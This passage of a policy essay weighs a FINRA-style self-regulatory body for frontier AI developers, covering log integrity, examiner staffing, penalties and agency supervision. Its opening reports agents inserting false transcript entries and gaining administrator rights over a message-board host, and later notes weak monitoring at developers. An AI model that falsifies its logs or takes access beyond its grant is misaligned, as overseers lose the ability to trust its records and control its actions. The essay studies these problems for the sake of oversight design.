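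METR estimated that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries of this sort. The ones it found were all small, obvious tests, but more skillful tampering would have been harder to detect. Some of the agents' software environments had also reset, erasing parts of their transcripts. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system hosting the message board, although METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the messages.

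Developers could get some of the protection of a second copy by immediately sending their logs to a separate system that agents cannot change. They could also send the SRO a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which would no longer match if anyone altered the logs later. This would not reveal false entries that an agent made before the logs were fingerprinted. METR argued in October that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

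Examiners would still need confirmation from outside the developer, as they did with Madoff. Hugging Face reported that it cut off OpenAI's agents on July 13, and METR's analysis of OpenAI's transcripts matched that report. Hugging Face's account was valuable because the agents had not written it. But when agents misbehave entirely within one company, there may be no outside victim to ask.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out major deception by the developer. For now, an SRO could therefore catch careless developers more reliably than those determined to deceive it.

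Collecting the records would also create a security risk. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. METR said attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in 2026, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An SRO could reduce the risk by leaving most logs with the developers and storing only the fingerprints, while keeping the right to inspect those logs.

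### Enough qualified examiners

FINRA's examiners can learn from decades of similar cases, and many firms sell the same products. AI examiners would face new systems every few months, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the people able to test them are scarce and increasingly work for private companies. Thomas expects an engineer to cost $1 million a year. At that rate, the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months of 2026 would pay for about 71 engineers for one year.

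An AI self-regulatory body could supervise each member more closely than FINRA does because it would have far fewer members. FINRA had about 720 examiners and managers in 2024 for more than 3,000 firms. If an AI body employed 200 engineers to oversee six developers, it could assign 33 to each and keep them there all year. It would also know each developer well enough to notice a sudden change in behavior.

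However, examiners who spend years inside one company may adopt its views, and they would have few other places to work. Moving them between developers every year or two would reduce that risk, although they could carry secrets to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction. With salaries this high, a waiting period would be expensive, but patent examiners and credit analysts have favored future employers often enough to justify the cost.

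### Punishing one of six members

Six companies signed the White House accord. If six members split a $120 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. Expelling one would cut the budget by a sixth, and the other five would each have to pay $4 million more to restore it. If FINRA's 3,184 members paid equal shares, expelling one would cut its income by about 0.03 percent.

The calculation overstates the difference somewhat, because FINRA's largest members pay far more than an equal share. It also leaves out the harm that expelling a developer would do to its customers. If membership were compulsory, an expelled developer could not sell frontier models in the United States, and thousands of businesses might depend on those models. An SRO would therefore probably never expel a developer, and developers would know this.

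Thomas's levy on computing companies is a good solution to the budget problem. If a developer left the market, the cloud companies would probably rent the chips it had been using to another customer and keep paying the levy. Thomas also proposes that the statute set upper and lower limits on the levy, so that the industry could not underfund the SRO. The levy would not make expulsion less disruptive for customers.

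The SRO would therefore need smaller penalties that it could use often. FINRA's record fine of $57 million would mean little to a company that spends billions on a model. Delaying a model's release could hurt the company more. If a new model stays ahead of its competitors for only a few months, a six-week delay would remove much of its value, and the SRO would lose no income. Each delay would still need quick government review if the courts applied the reasoning of the Alpine case.

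The SRO could also punish individuals. Thomas suggests that the safety officers who sign off on tests might need an SRO license that would follow them from job to job. Revoking it would resemble barring a broker. Licensing could make safety officers bolder, because they could tell their employers that approving a bad test would end their careers. But it could also turn them into scapegoats for executives who overruled them, so anyone with the power to approve a release should need a license too.

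Supporters also expect developers to want strict enforcement against each other. Thomas argues that each rule costs some companies more than others, so at least one developer will always gain from enforcing it. If developer A has already paid for strong security, for example, it will want examiners to check whether developer B has too. This argument is more plausible for AI developers than it was for the Nasdaq dealers, who all profited from wide spreads.

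The argument is weaker when every developer has the same problem. METR and its colleagues found weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company would obviously gain from a strict rule on monitoring. In a body with only six members, each developer also knows that a complaint against a competitor may bring one in return. A developer may suspect that a rival skipped a test but cannot see the rival's records. Rivals could supply tips and political support, but the examiners would still have to find the evidence.

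### A supervisor that can step in

A supervising agency would have to do more than approve the SRO's rules. Thomas would give the SRO a legal duty to enforce them, let the agency punish it if it fails to, and let the agency bring its own cases against developers. FINRA and the SEC have a similar relationship, but Stanford's customers went unprotected while each regulator thought the other was handling his certificates of deposit. A statute for AI should make either the agency or the SRO responsible for each serious incident from the first day and require them to share their findings.

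The agency would also need its own engineers and its own right to see the logs. Without them, it would have to ask the SRO to explain every test result, and the model of DeMarzo and colleagues implies that an SRO has little reason to fear a takeover by an agency that could not do the work itself.

The agency overseeing the SRO could check its work by repeating a sample of its examinations. If the SRO conducted 60 examinations a year across six developers, the agency could pick six of them at random and redo the technical tests, much as the SEC re-examines some of the firms that FINRA has inspected. Random selection would let the agency estimate how often the SRO missed something, which the SEC cannot do because it chooses its checks largely from referrals. Six cases a year would give only a rough estimate, but any serious error would justify a closer look.

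Brundage and colleagues propose that a supervised private body oversee AI auditors instead, much like the board that oversees company auditors. It would set standards for AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. This body would need fewer engineers than an SRO that examined developers itself. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would give the body auditors to oversee. Developers might still choose the most lenient auditor unless the body assigned auditors itself.
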